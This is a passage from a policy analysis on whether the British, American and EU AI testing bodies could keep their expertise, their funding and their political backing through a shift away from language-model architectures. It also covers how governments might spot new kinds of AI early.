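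The US centre does not seem to publish a headcount. In March 2026 it was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, complains that officials rarely get briefings on frontier AI because the government has too few experts to give them.

### What the job advertisements ask for

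Four job advertisements from 2026, three from the UK institute and one from the European Commission, suggest that experience with language models is a small part of most job descriptions but is often required. Four is a small sample, and advertisements show what employers wanted, which may differ from what their staff do.

The most specialised job advert is the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team that studies why AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. It lists 13 requirements across two roles. Only two concern experience with language models, and most of the others, such as writing good code and spotting flawed arguments, would suit many kinds of research. But a robotics researcher who met the other 11 would still fail those two. The team's work covers "changes in model architectures", so the institute requires experience with the current architecture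 from people who will study changes to it.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* role requires much less specialised knowledge. The manager must be fluent enough in frontier AI to challenge researchers, but the other five requirements concern planning, judgement and working with technical people. The European Commission's advertisement divides its technology specialists into ten groups. Two include skills tied to language models, such as knowledge of prompt injection, alongside broader ones such as computer vision and risk assessment. None of the ten mentions robotics or reinforcement learning.

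The British AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, an older job advertisement for the team that tests safeguards, lists 12 selection criteria. Four concern current AI models and how to test them. The other eight, which include choosing research problems, writing code and learning through coaching, would apply in almost any technical research job.

### Skill by skill

Nobody has measured how well these skills would transfer, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

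| Skill | Reasoning-model case | Large non-language case | Low-compute case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design and statistics | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps most |
| Security engineering | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps most |
| Biology and chemistry | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
| Machine-learning engineering | Keeps its value | Keeps most | Keeps some |
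| Prompting and agent scaffolding | Keeps most | Loses nearly all | Depends on whether the learner uses language |
| Interpretability of transformers | Keeps most | Keeps some | Probably loses most |
| Law and negotiation | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |

Statisticians would have to adjust if a system kept learning, because they usually treat repeated attempts at a task as independent. An agent that learned from its first attempt would be slightly different on the second. Psychologists and doctors have long dealt with this problem in people, so the institutes could borrow their methods. Testers could also restore a saved copy of the agent before each attempt.

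Machine-learning engineers would keep their general programming skills and much of their knowledge of chips. The British advertisement for the oversight team lists experience with models of about 100 billion parameters or more as an advantage. Engineers with that experience know how to split a model across many machines and keep it running. That skill would be just as useful for a very large world model, but of little use for Byrnes's learner, which might train on one gaming chip.

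Scaffolding is the software that surrounds a language model and gives it tools, memory and repeated chances to act. Writing it takes practical knowledge, such as how to phrase an instruction and what a model tends to do when a tool fails. Reasoning models made some of that knowledge obsolete. Telling earlier models to think step by step often improved their answers, but reasoning models do this without being told. An agent with no text interface would make nearly all the rest obsolete, although engineers who had built scaffolding would still be good at connecting software systems.

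Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to work out what it is computing. Some of their methods also work on networks that don't process language. Probes, which are small programs trained to detect whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, work on image networks too. Some world models are also built from transformers, like language models. But a researcher studying a language model can often guess what an internal pattern means by reading the sentences that activate it. If she were studying an agent that took in pressure readings from an industrial plant, she would need help from an engineer who understood the plant. A brain-like learner might have no comparable layers to examine.

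### What labour economics suggests

In *Human Capital* (1964), Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which is worth more at the firm that provides it. He argued that firms in a competitive market have little reason to pay for general training, because workers can take it elsewhere. Workers pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

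Skill with language models is general by Becker's definition, because every leading laboratory wants it, even though a change of architecture could destroy much of its value. The New York Times reports that many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". Many presumably did so out of a sense of mission, but they also gain experience that companies will pay for later. The knowledge specific to their employer is mostly about government, such as how to brief a minister or whom to call at the National Cyber Security Centre. That knowledge would survive a new architecture, but an institute loses much of it when someone resigns.

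Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg's 2010 paper *How General Is Human Capital?* tested how well skills transfer between occupations. They combined German men's employment records from 1975 to 2001 with surveys of the tasks people performed in each occupation, and used the surveys to measure how similar occupations were. Workers tended to move to occupations with similar tasks, and skills tied to tasks accounted for up to 52% of their wage growth. Gathmann and Schönberg concluded that skills were more portable than economists had thought.

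We can apply their measure of similarity to an invented example. Suppose a tester of language models spends 40% of her time on coding, 30% on designing experiments, 20% on prompting and 10% on writing up results. After a change of architecture, she spends the 20% on building simulations instead. Multiplying each task's old and new shares and adding the products gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. Dividing by 0.30, the sum of the squared shares in either job, gives a similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The result depends on how finely we divide the tasks, because coding a chatbot test and coding a robot test count here as the same task. Even so, a tester whose main tool became obsolete could find most of her job familiar.

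David Deming and Kadeem Noray's *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020) is less reassuring. They used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills employers wanted were changing, and compared this with graduates' earnings. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large earnings advantage, but it shrinks quickly. An earlier version of the paper estimated that it fell by more than half in the first decade of work. Many of these graduates move to occupations that change more slowly. Deming and Noray explain these patterns as the result of two opposing effects, workers learning on the job and their existing skills going out of date.

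If the advantage halves in ten years at a steady rate, it falls by about a third in six. This is only a loose guide to how fast technical knowledge ages, because the advantage also shrinks when other graduates catch up, and because the decline is gradual, whereas a new architecture could arrive within a year or two.

### Researchers who have already changed subject

AI researchers have been through a shift like this before. Many who now study language models started out in computer vision, games or robotics, and brought some of their methods with them. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. Companies later used the same method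 to train chatbots, and Christiano became the first head of AI safety at the US institute.

Geoffrey Irving, until recently the UK institute's chief scientist, followed a similar path. In 2018 he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems could debate a question while a weaker judge decided who was right. They first tried it on images of handwritten digits. A judge that could see only six pixels identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Researchers now study debate as a way to supervise language models. Irving later led teams that built DeepMind's first large language models, according to Resolution, the nonprofit he has since co-founded.

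Irving told 80,000 Hours that during that period his team trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write racist poems. An evaluator who remembered that would have a reason to retest a plant agent before it was installed in a new factory, even if it had behaved safely in another.

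Christopher Summerfield became a research director at the UK institute after working at Oxford, where he studied how human brains make decisions. That background would be especially relevant to a brain-like learner.

These careers show that some researchers can make the move, but people who failed to adapt are harder to find. The shift to language models also took several years and left much in place, including neural networks, the software for training them and the chips. The large non-language case would probably preserve all three, but the low-compute case might not.

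### Turnover and obsolescence

None of the three bodies seems to publish a turnover rate, and the UK institute has existed for only three years. But many of the UK institute's senior people have left their posts. In 2026 it changed its director and lost its chief scientist, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up that full-time post in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The US centre's director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

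If half of an institute's staff leave every three years, the share remaining after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/3), or a quarter after six years. If a change of architecture then made a third of each person's knowledge useless, the institute would have lost 75% of today's expertise to departures and only another 8% to obsolescence. Departures alone would remove a third of today's expertise in about 21 months.

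More than a quarter of the staff could remain after six years, because people who have already stayed a long time are often less likely to leave. For example, 40 of 100 staff might be career officials, 5% of whom leave each year, while 36% of the other 60 leave each year. Half of the 100 would still be gone after three years, but about a third would remain after six.

A government could also lose nearly everyone who understands one subject while keeping most of its staff, because people sometimes leave together. Several members of the UK institute's alignment team, which ran a £30 million research programme, left with Irving to start Resolution.

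Some staff stay involved after they leave. Leung became the institute's vice-chair, and Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he will continue to advise it. The larger objection to the turnover argument is that institutes replace the people who leave. If an institute changed its job advertisements on the day of a shift in architecture, it could fill half its posts with suitable specialists within three years without dismissing anyone. Turnover would then help the institute update its expertise, but only if it knew whom to hire, and those people might all work for the company that had invented the new method.

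New staff would also need what their predecessors knew. Test software is one way to pass it on, but code rarely shows why somebody chose a test or what they tried first. An institute could write down those reasons, along with failed tests and past disagreements with companies. It would also need to keep the power to hire unusual people quickly.

### Hiring powers and pay

The UK institute can pay technical staff up to £145,000 a year, made up of a £74,605 civil service salary and a £70,395 technical allowance. It justifies the higher pay by the need for deep expertise in fields that include "advanced AI architectures". That wording doesn't limit the allowance to people who know language models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than companies do.

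Other employers would compete for specialists in a new architecture. Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's reinforcement-learning company, is also in London. Resolution, which has a $160 million grant, advertises pay well above what universities and most nonprofits offer.

Nationality rules could matter as much as pay. Suppose the best available expert on a new kind of robot controller is a Swiss citizen working in Zurich. The UK institute could hire her, because it accepts almost all nationalities for technical posts and can sponsor visas. But AI Security Institute's *Careers* says that some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The AI Office's advertised posts are open only to EU citizens, and the US centre requires American citizenship for its research scientist post.

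The EU's hiring process is also slow. Applicants for the 2027 posts had to respond by 8 September 2026 and must pass a general test for contract staff. Their contracts last one year at first and six at most, so the AI Office will eventually have to replace anyone who stays on that type of contract.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research centre for AI to get around the US government's hiring limits. Outside organisations run such centres for the government, so they can set their own pay and recruit without the civil service's procedures.

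Britain already has a cheaper measure. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* invites researchers with ideas for how to control and investigate AI agents more than a year from now, even if their skills do not fit the institute's current research. The institute promises to contact them if a suitable role arises. It could extend the invitation to roboticists and process-safety engineers, and start security checks on a few of them before it needed to hire anyone.

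## Can the institutes survive politics long enough to matter?

The British and American institutes have each survived a change of governing party. In 2026, however, the US centre lost two directors, stopped most of its public reporting and became less independent of the White House, while the UK institute kept its funding and went on publishing. Political survival matters for a change of architecture because staff who could learn to test a factory agent can't help if a government has dispersed them before anyone builds one, and can help little more if they keep their jobs but nobody in power listens to them.

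### The US centre

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the standards agency NIST. No statute established it, so after President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, its survival depended on the new administration's goodwill. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". Its director had already left, and its staff took no part in that month's AI summit in Paris.

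The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the centre inside NIST, with its voluntary agreements with companies intact, and gave it the added job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

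Two phrases in the centre's mandate could limit its work after a change of architecture. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and its work concerns "commercial AI systems". The first phrase could exclude an agent whose risks nobody has demonstrated because nobody has tested it, and the second could exclude systems from a laboratory that sells nothing. Because these are a minister's instructions and not a statute, a confident director could interpret them broadly.

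The centre's leadership has been unsettled. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he was still completing the hiring formalities when the department picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, instead. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Burns had been in the job for four days. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk repeats a Washington Post account that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

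If that account is right, a government may struggle to hire the experts it needs after a change of architecture, because excluding a company's former employees could exclude nearly everyone who understands the method the company invented.

Testing continued under Fall. The centre extended its agreements to three more companies in May, and NIST said experts from other agencies still took part in evaluations through a taskforce the centre runs. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the centre had little influence that summer on the government's decisions about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before the Commerce Department restricted it, yet the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

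A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre was still expected to test models and share results within government.

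Despite the halt, the centre and the UK institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted it in a letter to Lutnick. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study them under Trump's own AI plan.

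Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director and still held the role in November.

By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with Trump's order on terminology. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November,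 cited two former officials who said the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

The US centre receives $10 million a year, which the AP puts at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The publication Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one, because it includes a loan that brings the centre's funds this year to about $15 million. It also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the US centre has only a few dozen people. An organisation of that size would struggle to run its current tests while preparing for an unfamiliar architecture.

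### The UK institute

Britain's institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which a Conservative government announced £100 million in early 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and in February 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

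In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, calls the new remit clearer and more focused. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, published its first report on trends in AI abilities, and built a test for early signs that a model could copy itself. It still did some research on AI's effects on public opinion, including an experiment on AI persuasion, published that year, with more than 76,000 participants.

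The subjects Britain dropped matter less for large non-language systems than for chatbots, while those it kept, including cyberattacks and dangerous biology and chemistry, would still matter. A government preparing for a change of architecture might have made similar cuts, though there is no sign that ministers had one in mind.

The institute is also better connected than the US centre. Transformer notes that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, that a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in 2025, and that Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. Those relationships give other parts of government a reason to defend it. But they depend on particular people, and the institute now has a different director and chief technology officer.

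The UK institute's legal position is weaker than its budget suggests. In 2024 Labour ministers said they would legislate to make it an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from the government of the day. Kraus observed in August 2025 that Britain was still delaying its AI legislation. As long as the institute has no statute of its own, a minister could close it without Parliament having to repeal a law.

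### The international network

In autumn 2024 the United States announced a network of AI safety institutes, with members including Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "institutes", and Beaumont says it reflects a shared commitment to evidence.

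The members still cooperate on some technical work. Kraus reports that several institutes were testing models together in 2025 and that Britain and Canada had signed a separate agreement. The diplomacy around the network, however, weakened. The summits of 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but the Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment, and neither Britain nor the United States signed its closing statement.

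Kraus thinks the Trump administration was a major cause of this turn but not the only one. France, which had a promising AI company in Mistral, opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. France now has AMI Labs as well, and Britain has Ineffable Intelligence. French or British officials might therefore see a new kind of AI before American ones do, and a working network would give them a way to share tests. But a government that hopes a domestic company will succeed may be reluctant to share doubts about it.

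### Preserved or hollowed out?

| Change | What survived | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| UK renaming, February 2025 | Staff, agreements and most tests | Work on bias and freedom of speech |
| First US renaming, June 2025 | Place in NIST, agreements, tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | A broad safety mandate |
| Renaming of the network, 2025 | Technical cooperation | The public commitment to safety in its name |
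| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Agreements and testing | A director with experience at leading laboratories |
| Publication halt, June 2026 | Testing inside government | Most public reports |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Testing, under an acting director | Permanent leadership |
| Second US renaming and closer White House control, autumn 2026 | The centre's budget and formal place in the Commerce Department | Some independence |

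People disagreed about the first American renaming as soon as it happened. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan and industry support. Carvao (2025) argued that the name marked a real change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

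Events over the following year mostly supported Carson's view. The centre went on testing models and signed up more companies, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Johnson wrote in July 2026, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, that the centre had quietly become a key hub for judging the dangers of AI. A new name probably made it easier for the administration to keep an institute that Biden had founded.

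The changes since April 2026 fit the pessimistic reading much better, and they have little to do with names. The AP reports that some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since Transformer's main complaint was that nobody had to listen to the centre. But the officials who would hear its findings sooner could also withhold them from the public. Critics in the AP's report worry that officials might do so to please the industry.

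That loss of independence could be especially harmful when the architecture is unfamiliar. If the centre reports that a well-known chatbot helps people make weapons, outside researchers can try to repeat the result. But there may be no other evidence when the centre finds that a new company's private agent behaves dangerously in a simulated chemical plant. An official who dislikes that finding could suppress it without anyone outside noticing.

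### How often governments close agencies

The classic study is *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. He identified 175 organisations in the US executive branch of 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. He thought laws, friendly congressional committees, the groups that agencies serve and budgets that start from the previous year's figure helped them survive.

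Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so his survival figure leaves out any that opened and closed in between. He also counted an organisation as surviving if it kept a continuous identity, even when its name and duties changed. By that definition, the US centre has survived.

David Lewis corrected the first problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 62% of them had closed by the end of that period. Political turnover was a main cause, and agencies were at greater risk when their opponents came to power. In a later article, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from presidential control lasted longer.

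We can turn both results into rough yearly risks of closure. If Kaufman's 175 organisations faced a constant risk, it was about 0.3% a year, or 2% over six years. If governments created Lewis's agencies at an even pace over 51 years and each agency faced the same yearly risk, *h*, the share still open at the end would be (1 − e^(−51*h*))/(51*h*). Setting this equal to 38% gives an *h* of just under 5%, or about a one-in-four chance of closing within six years. The expected loss from that risk would be the same as from a change of architecture that was certain to make a quarter of an institute's work useless.

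Lewis's figure is the better guide to a young agency, because most of Kaufman's organisations had already existed for some time by 1923. The US centre is also vulnerable because it is small and has no statute. But both it and the UK institute have already survived the kind of political change that Lewis found most dangerous.

Both institutes will soon have to survive another national election. A new American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by August of that year. By Alexander's rule of thumb, the next advance as large as the transformer will probably come after both dates. A new government could also strengthen an institute, and a future president might restore the US centre's independence.

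### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once closed an expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), that had nearly every protection people now propose for the AI institutes. Congress had created the office by statute in 1972 to advise members on new technology, and its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 studies, on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing, and by the end cost around $22 million a year.

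In November 1994, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut spending and wanted to start with Congress itself. Some also thought that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced its studies too slowly, or that other bodies could do the work. Congress stopped funding OTA, which closed in September 1995. Congress did not repeal the 1972 law that created the office, so OTA still has a legal basis but no money or staff.

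OTA served Congress, so it falls outside Kaufman's study of the executive branch, but its closure fits Lewis's finding about political turnover. The closure also shows how slowly a government replaces lost expertise. GAO, Congress's auditor, began technology assessments as an experiment in 2002 but didn't set up a larger science and technology team until 2019, 24 years after OTA closed. A country that lost its AI institute could probably rebuild faster, because today's companies and nonprofits employ many people with the right skills, but even a two-year delay could matter after a change of architecture.

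### What could protect the institutes

**A statute** would make it harder for a minister acting alone to abolish an institute. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the US centre into law. According to the publication Transformer, this should protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it attract staff. The bill would not by itself end the publication halt or prevent informal White House control. Congress would have to add those protections, for example by requiring the centre to publish its methods after removing dangerous details.

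The committee's bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the right number was. A cap that suits the centre's current work could stop it from quickly hiring roboticists or reinforcement-learning specialists while it still needs people to test language models.

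**Multi-year money** would let an institute start research that becomes useful only after a change of architecture. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew that amendment too. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. OTA closed because Congress didn't appropriate money for it. A fund that the centre could spend over several years would offer more protection, because a hostile Congress would have to take the money back rather than just leave it out of the next budget.

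**Another host** might suit the centre better. Transformer reports that the bill asks for a study of moving it out of NIST, and that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Energy Department has national-security expertise and supercomputers, both of which would help with simulated factories. The centre would still be under the President's authority after a move. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority.

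Governments could also keep the same knowledge in several bodies. If three bodies each had an independent one-in-four chance of closing within six years, the chance of losing all three would be one in 64. But the risks to agencies under one president are far from independent. Executive Order 14409 gave part of the testing work to the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, which by the Brennan Center's account had already lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Institutes in different countries spread the risk better, although Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other.

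**Political and industry support** for the centre has had little effect. OpenAI called for a stronger centre about a week before the publication halt was reported. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish again where possible, and Khanna, a Democrat, pressed the administration in August. In November the AP was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing. Industry support might also weaken after a change of architecture, because the companies that now defend the centre have agreements to test language models, and a newcomer with a different kind of AI would have no such relationship to protect.

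An institute can protect its work by publishing it, which takes no new laws and little money. Anyone can still read OTA's studies, three decades after it closed. If the UK institute closed, other testers could keep using Inspect, its open-source test software. Budd argued that publication helps researchers outside government build on the centre's work. It would also help the centre's successors, who might never find an unpublished evaluation after the agency had changed its name, director and place in government.

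## Could governments notice a new kind of AI before it becomes dangerous?

The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below its compute threshold, and the UK institute can hire a roboticist, but only after someone notices a reason to. Governments would probably know about a well-funded company working on a new kind of AI, because such companies seek publicity. They would find it much harder to tell when the company's system had become dangerous, and they might not notice a small group with a cheap method at all.

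### Signals and who watches them

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) was an early proposal for government monitoring. Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge and Clark a co-founder of Anthropic. They thought governments learned about AI too slowly because they relied mainly on calling in experts from time to time. They wanted officials to track the field continuously, as they track inflation. Officials would count papers to see which subjects were attracting researchers, follow scores on standard tests, and record who had the most computing power, data and talent. Changes in these resources might give earlier warning than test scores.

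Under the proposal, governments would examine products that any customer could buy, and would deliberately not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. They could therefore have noticed a laboratory with no product only through its papers, staff and spending.

| Signal | What it might reveal | Who watches it now |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | A new method, sometimes years early | Other researchers, and academic projects such as Stanford's AI Index |
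| Hiring | A team forming around a method | Investors, recruiters and journalists |
| Investment | A company with enough money to scale up | Investors and the press; government screeners when ownership changes |
| Chip purchases | Preparation for a large training run | Chip makers, cloud companies, export-control officials and Epoch AI |
| Benchmark jumps | A new ability | AI institutes, companies and research groups, mostly using text |
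| Company notifications | A model above a legal threshold | The European Commission |
| Whistleblowers | Work that a company keeps quiet | The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general, within the limits of their laws |
| Intelligence | Secret work, especially abroad | Intelligence agencies |

Governments already collect some of this information, but for other purposes. In Britain, an investor must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain AI fields. Even a single investor buying all of Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion round would have owned only about 22% of the company. The law exists to stop hostile owners and gives officials little reason to ask what a company is inventing.

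The laws that protect whistleblowers have similar gaps. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, at companies above a compute threshold. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and its AI Office opened a confidential channel for them in November 2025. Neither scheme is well suited to an engineer at a start-up who sees a low-compute learning system improve alarmingly fast. Her employer would fall below California's threshold, and inventing a learning algorithm does not breach the AI Act.

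Intelligence agencies could learn about work that nobody publishes or reports, though outsiders can't judge how closely they follow unusual AI research. In the United States, they are gaining a formal part in AI oversight. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has a role in the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). But the force works with six leading developers that are already well known.

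### Public bodies that look for new approaches

A Pentagon committee has the clearest duty to watch for new approaches. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set it up by April 2026. The committee must analyse technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. These include world models, neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain) and algorithms based on cognitive science, so its remit covers both the large non-language case and the brain-like learner that Byrnes expects.

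The committee may not do much with this mandate. By 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that it existed, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), although the Pentagon did not have to announce it. It has no staff or budget of its own, and may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Its senior members could easily pass the work to subordinates. In March, Republican Senator Jim Banks pressed the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans, but his letter concerned competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). A new laboratory in London or San Francisco might therefore not be a high priority for the committee.

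The committee also ends on 31 December 2027, at most 21 months after the deadline for creating it. By Alexander's rule of thumb, there is about a 16% chance of another advance as large as the transformer in a period that long. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would give the Pentagon's AI office a standing duty to prepare for AGI.

Britain has no equivalent law, but its AI Security Institute has a Strategic Awareness team. The institute's job advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, describes the team as tracking "key indicators and warning signals" and briefing senior officials. It asks for expertise in areas including scaling laws, model evaluations and the supply of computing power, which would help more with the next language model than with a replacement for language models. Applicants may also specialise in forecasting or national-security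 indicators, which depend less on the technology.

Outside the institute, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, meets government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technology trends (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026, *CETaS Outlook*). In April 2026 CETaS published a study of 15 emerging approaches to AI, including new architectures, training methods and hardware. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports CETaS's warning that the success of current methods may hide the potential of newer ones, partly because engineers have put so much effort into optimising the current ones. CETaS wants the government to monitor emerging paradigms and create a standing, cross-disciplinary group to assess AI for national security. These recommendations are close to what Whittlestone and Clark's paper proposed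 five years earlier.

### What the Trends Report can detect

Britain has gone further in measuring systems that already exist. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brings together the institute's first two years of tests. In those tests, the cyber tasks that models could complete half the time were doubling in length roughly every eight months, measured by how long a human expert would need. The report also covers chemistry and biology, software tasks, safeguards, self-replication and effects on users.

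A rival to language models could make great progress without affecting these results, for example if AMI Labs doubled the range of jobs its world model could plan. The systems tested were mostly general-purpose language models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Companies gave the institute access through a programming interface, so the sample contains systems that a company had already built and chosen to share. The biology questions require written answers, so they can't test a system that doesn't produce text.

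The report might offer an indirect clue, since laboratories would have more reason to try other methods if the eight-month doubling stopped. But researchers would need other evidence to learn which method was succeeding, and a new approach could overtake language models while they were still improving.

The institute did notice the shift to reasoning models, which it marks separately in some of its charts. It also showed how a government could monitor more than test scores. Its researchers went through public listings of software that connects AI agents to outside tools, and classified more than 1,000 finance-related connections by how much freedom they gave an agent. They found a shift towards tools that let agents carry out transactions. The same staff could search public code for unusual learning methods and record which ones other researchers had started to build on.

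The institute has said it plans to publish the report regularly. A few pages on systems it cannot yet test, such as robot controllers and world models, would at least show ministers how much of the field its tests do not cover.

### From the transformer to the first institutes

The history of language models gives a rough test of whether governments would have acted on early signals.

| Date | Event | Who could see it | Time before the first institutes |
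|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | Anyone following research on machine translation | 6 years 5 months |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 but withholds the full version | The press and the public | 4 years 9 months |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | AI researchers, and soon some software developers | 3 years 5 months |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Everyone | 11 months |

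An official reading the transformer paper in 2017 would have learned mainly about a better way to translate English into German and French. Four months later, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers, and two colleagues published a different design called capsule networks. It received plenty of press attention, but leading systems today do not use it. An official asked to predict which design would matter more could reasonably have chosen capsule networks.

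The evidence was much better by 2020. When OpenAI, where Clark was then policy director, announced GPT-2, it suggested that governments monitor AI progress more systematically. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The scaling-laws paper came out in January 2020. In May, the GPT-3 paper came out and Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. The papers, funding, chips and test results were all public, and they all suggested that this kind of AI was advancing.

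Governments mostly did not act on them. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later. Whittlestone and Clark themselves cited the scaling laws in August 2021 but took most of their examples from computer vision. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and by that November Britain and the United States had AI safety institutes.

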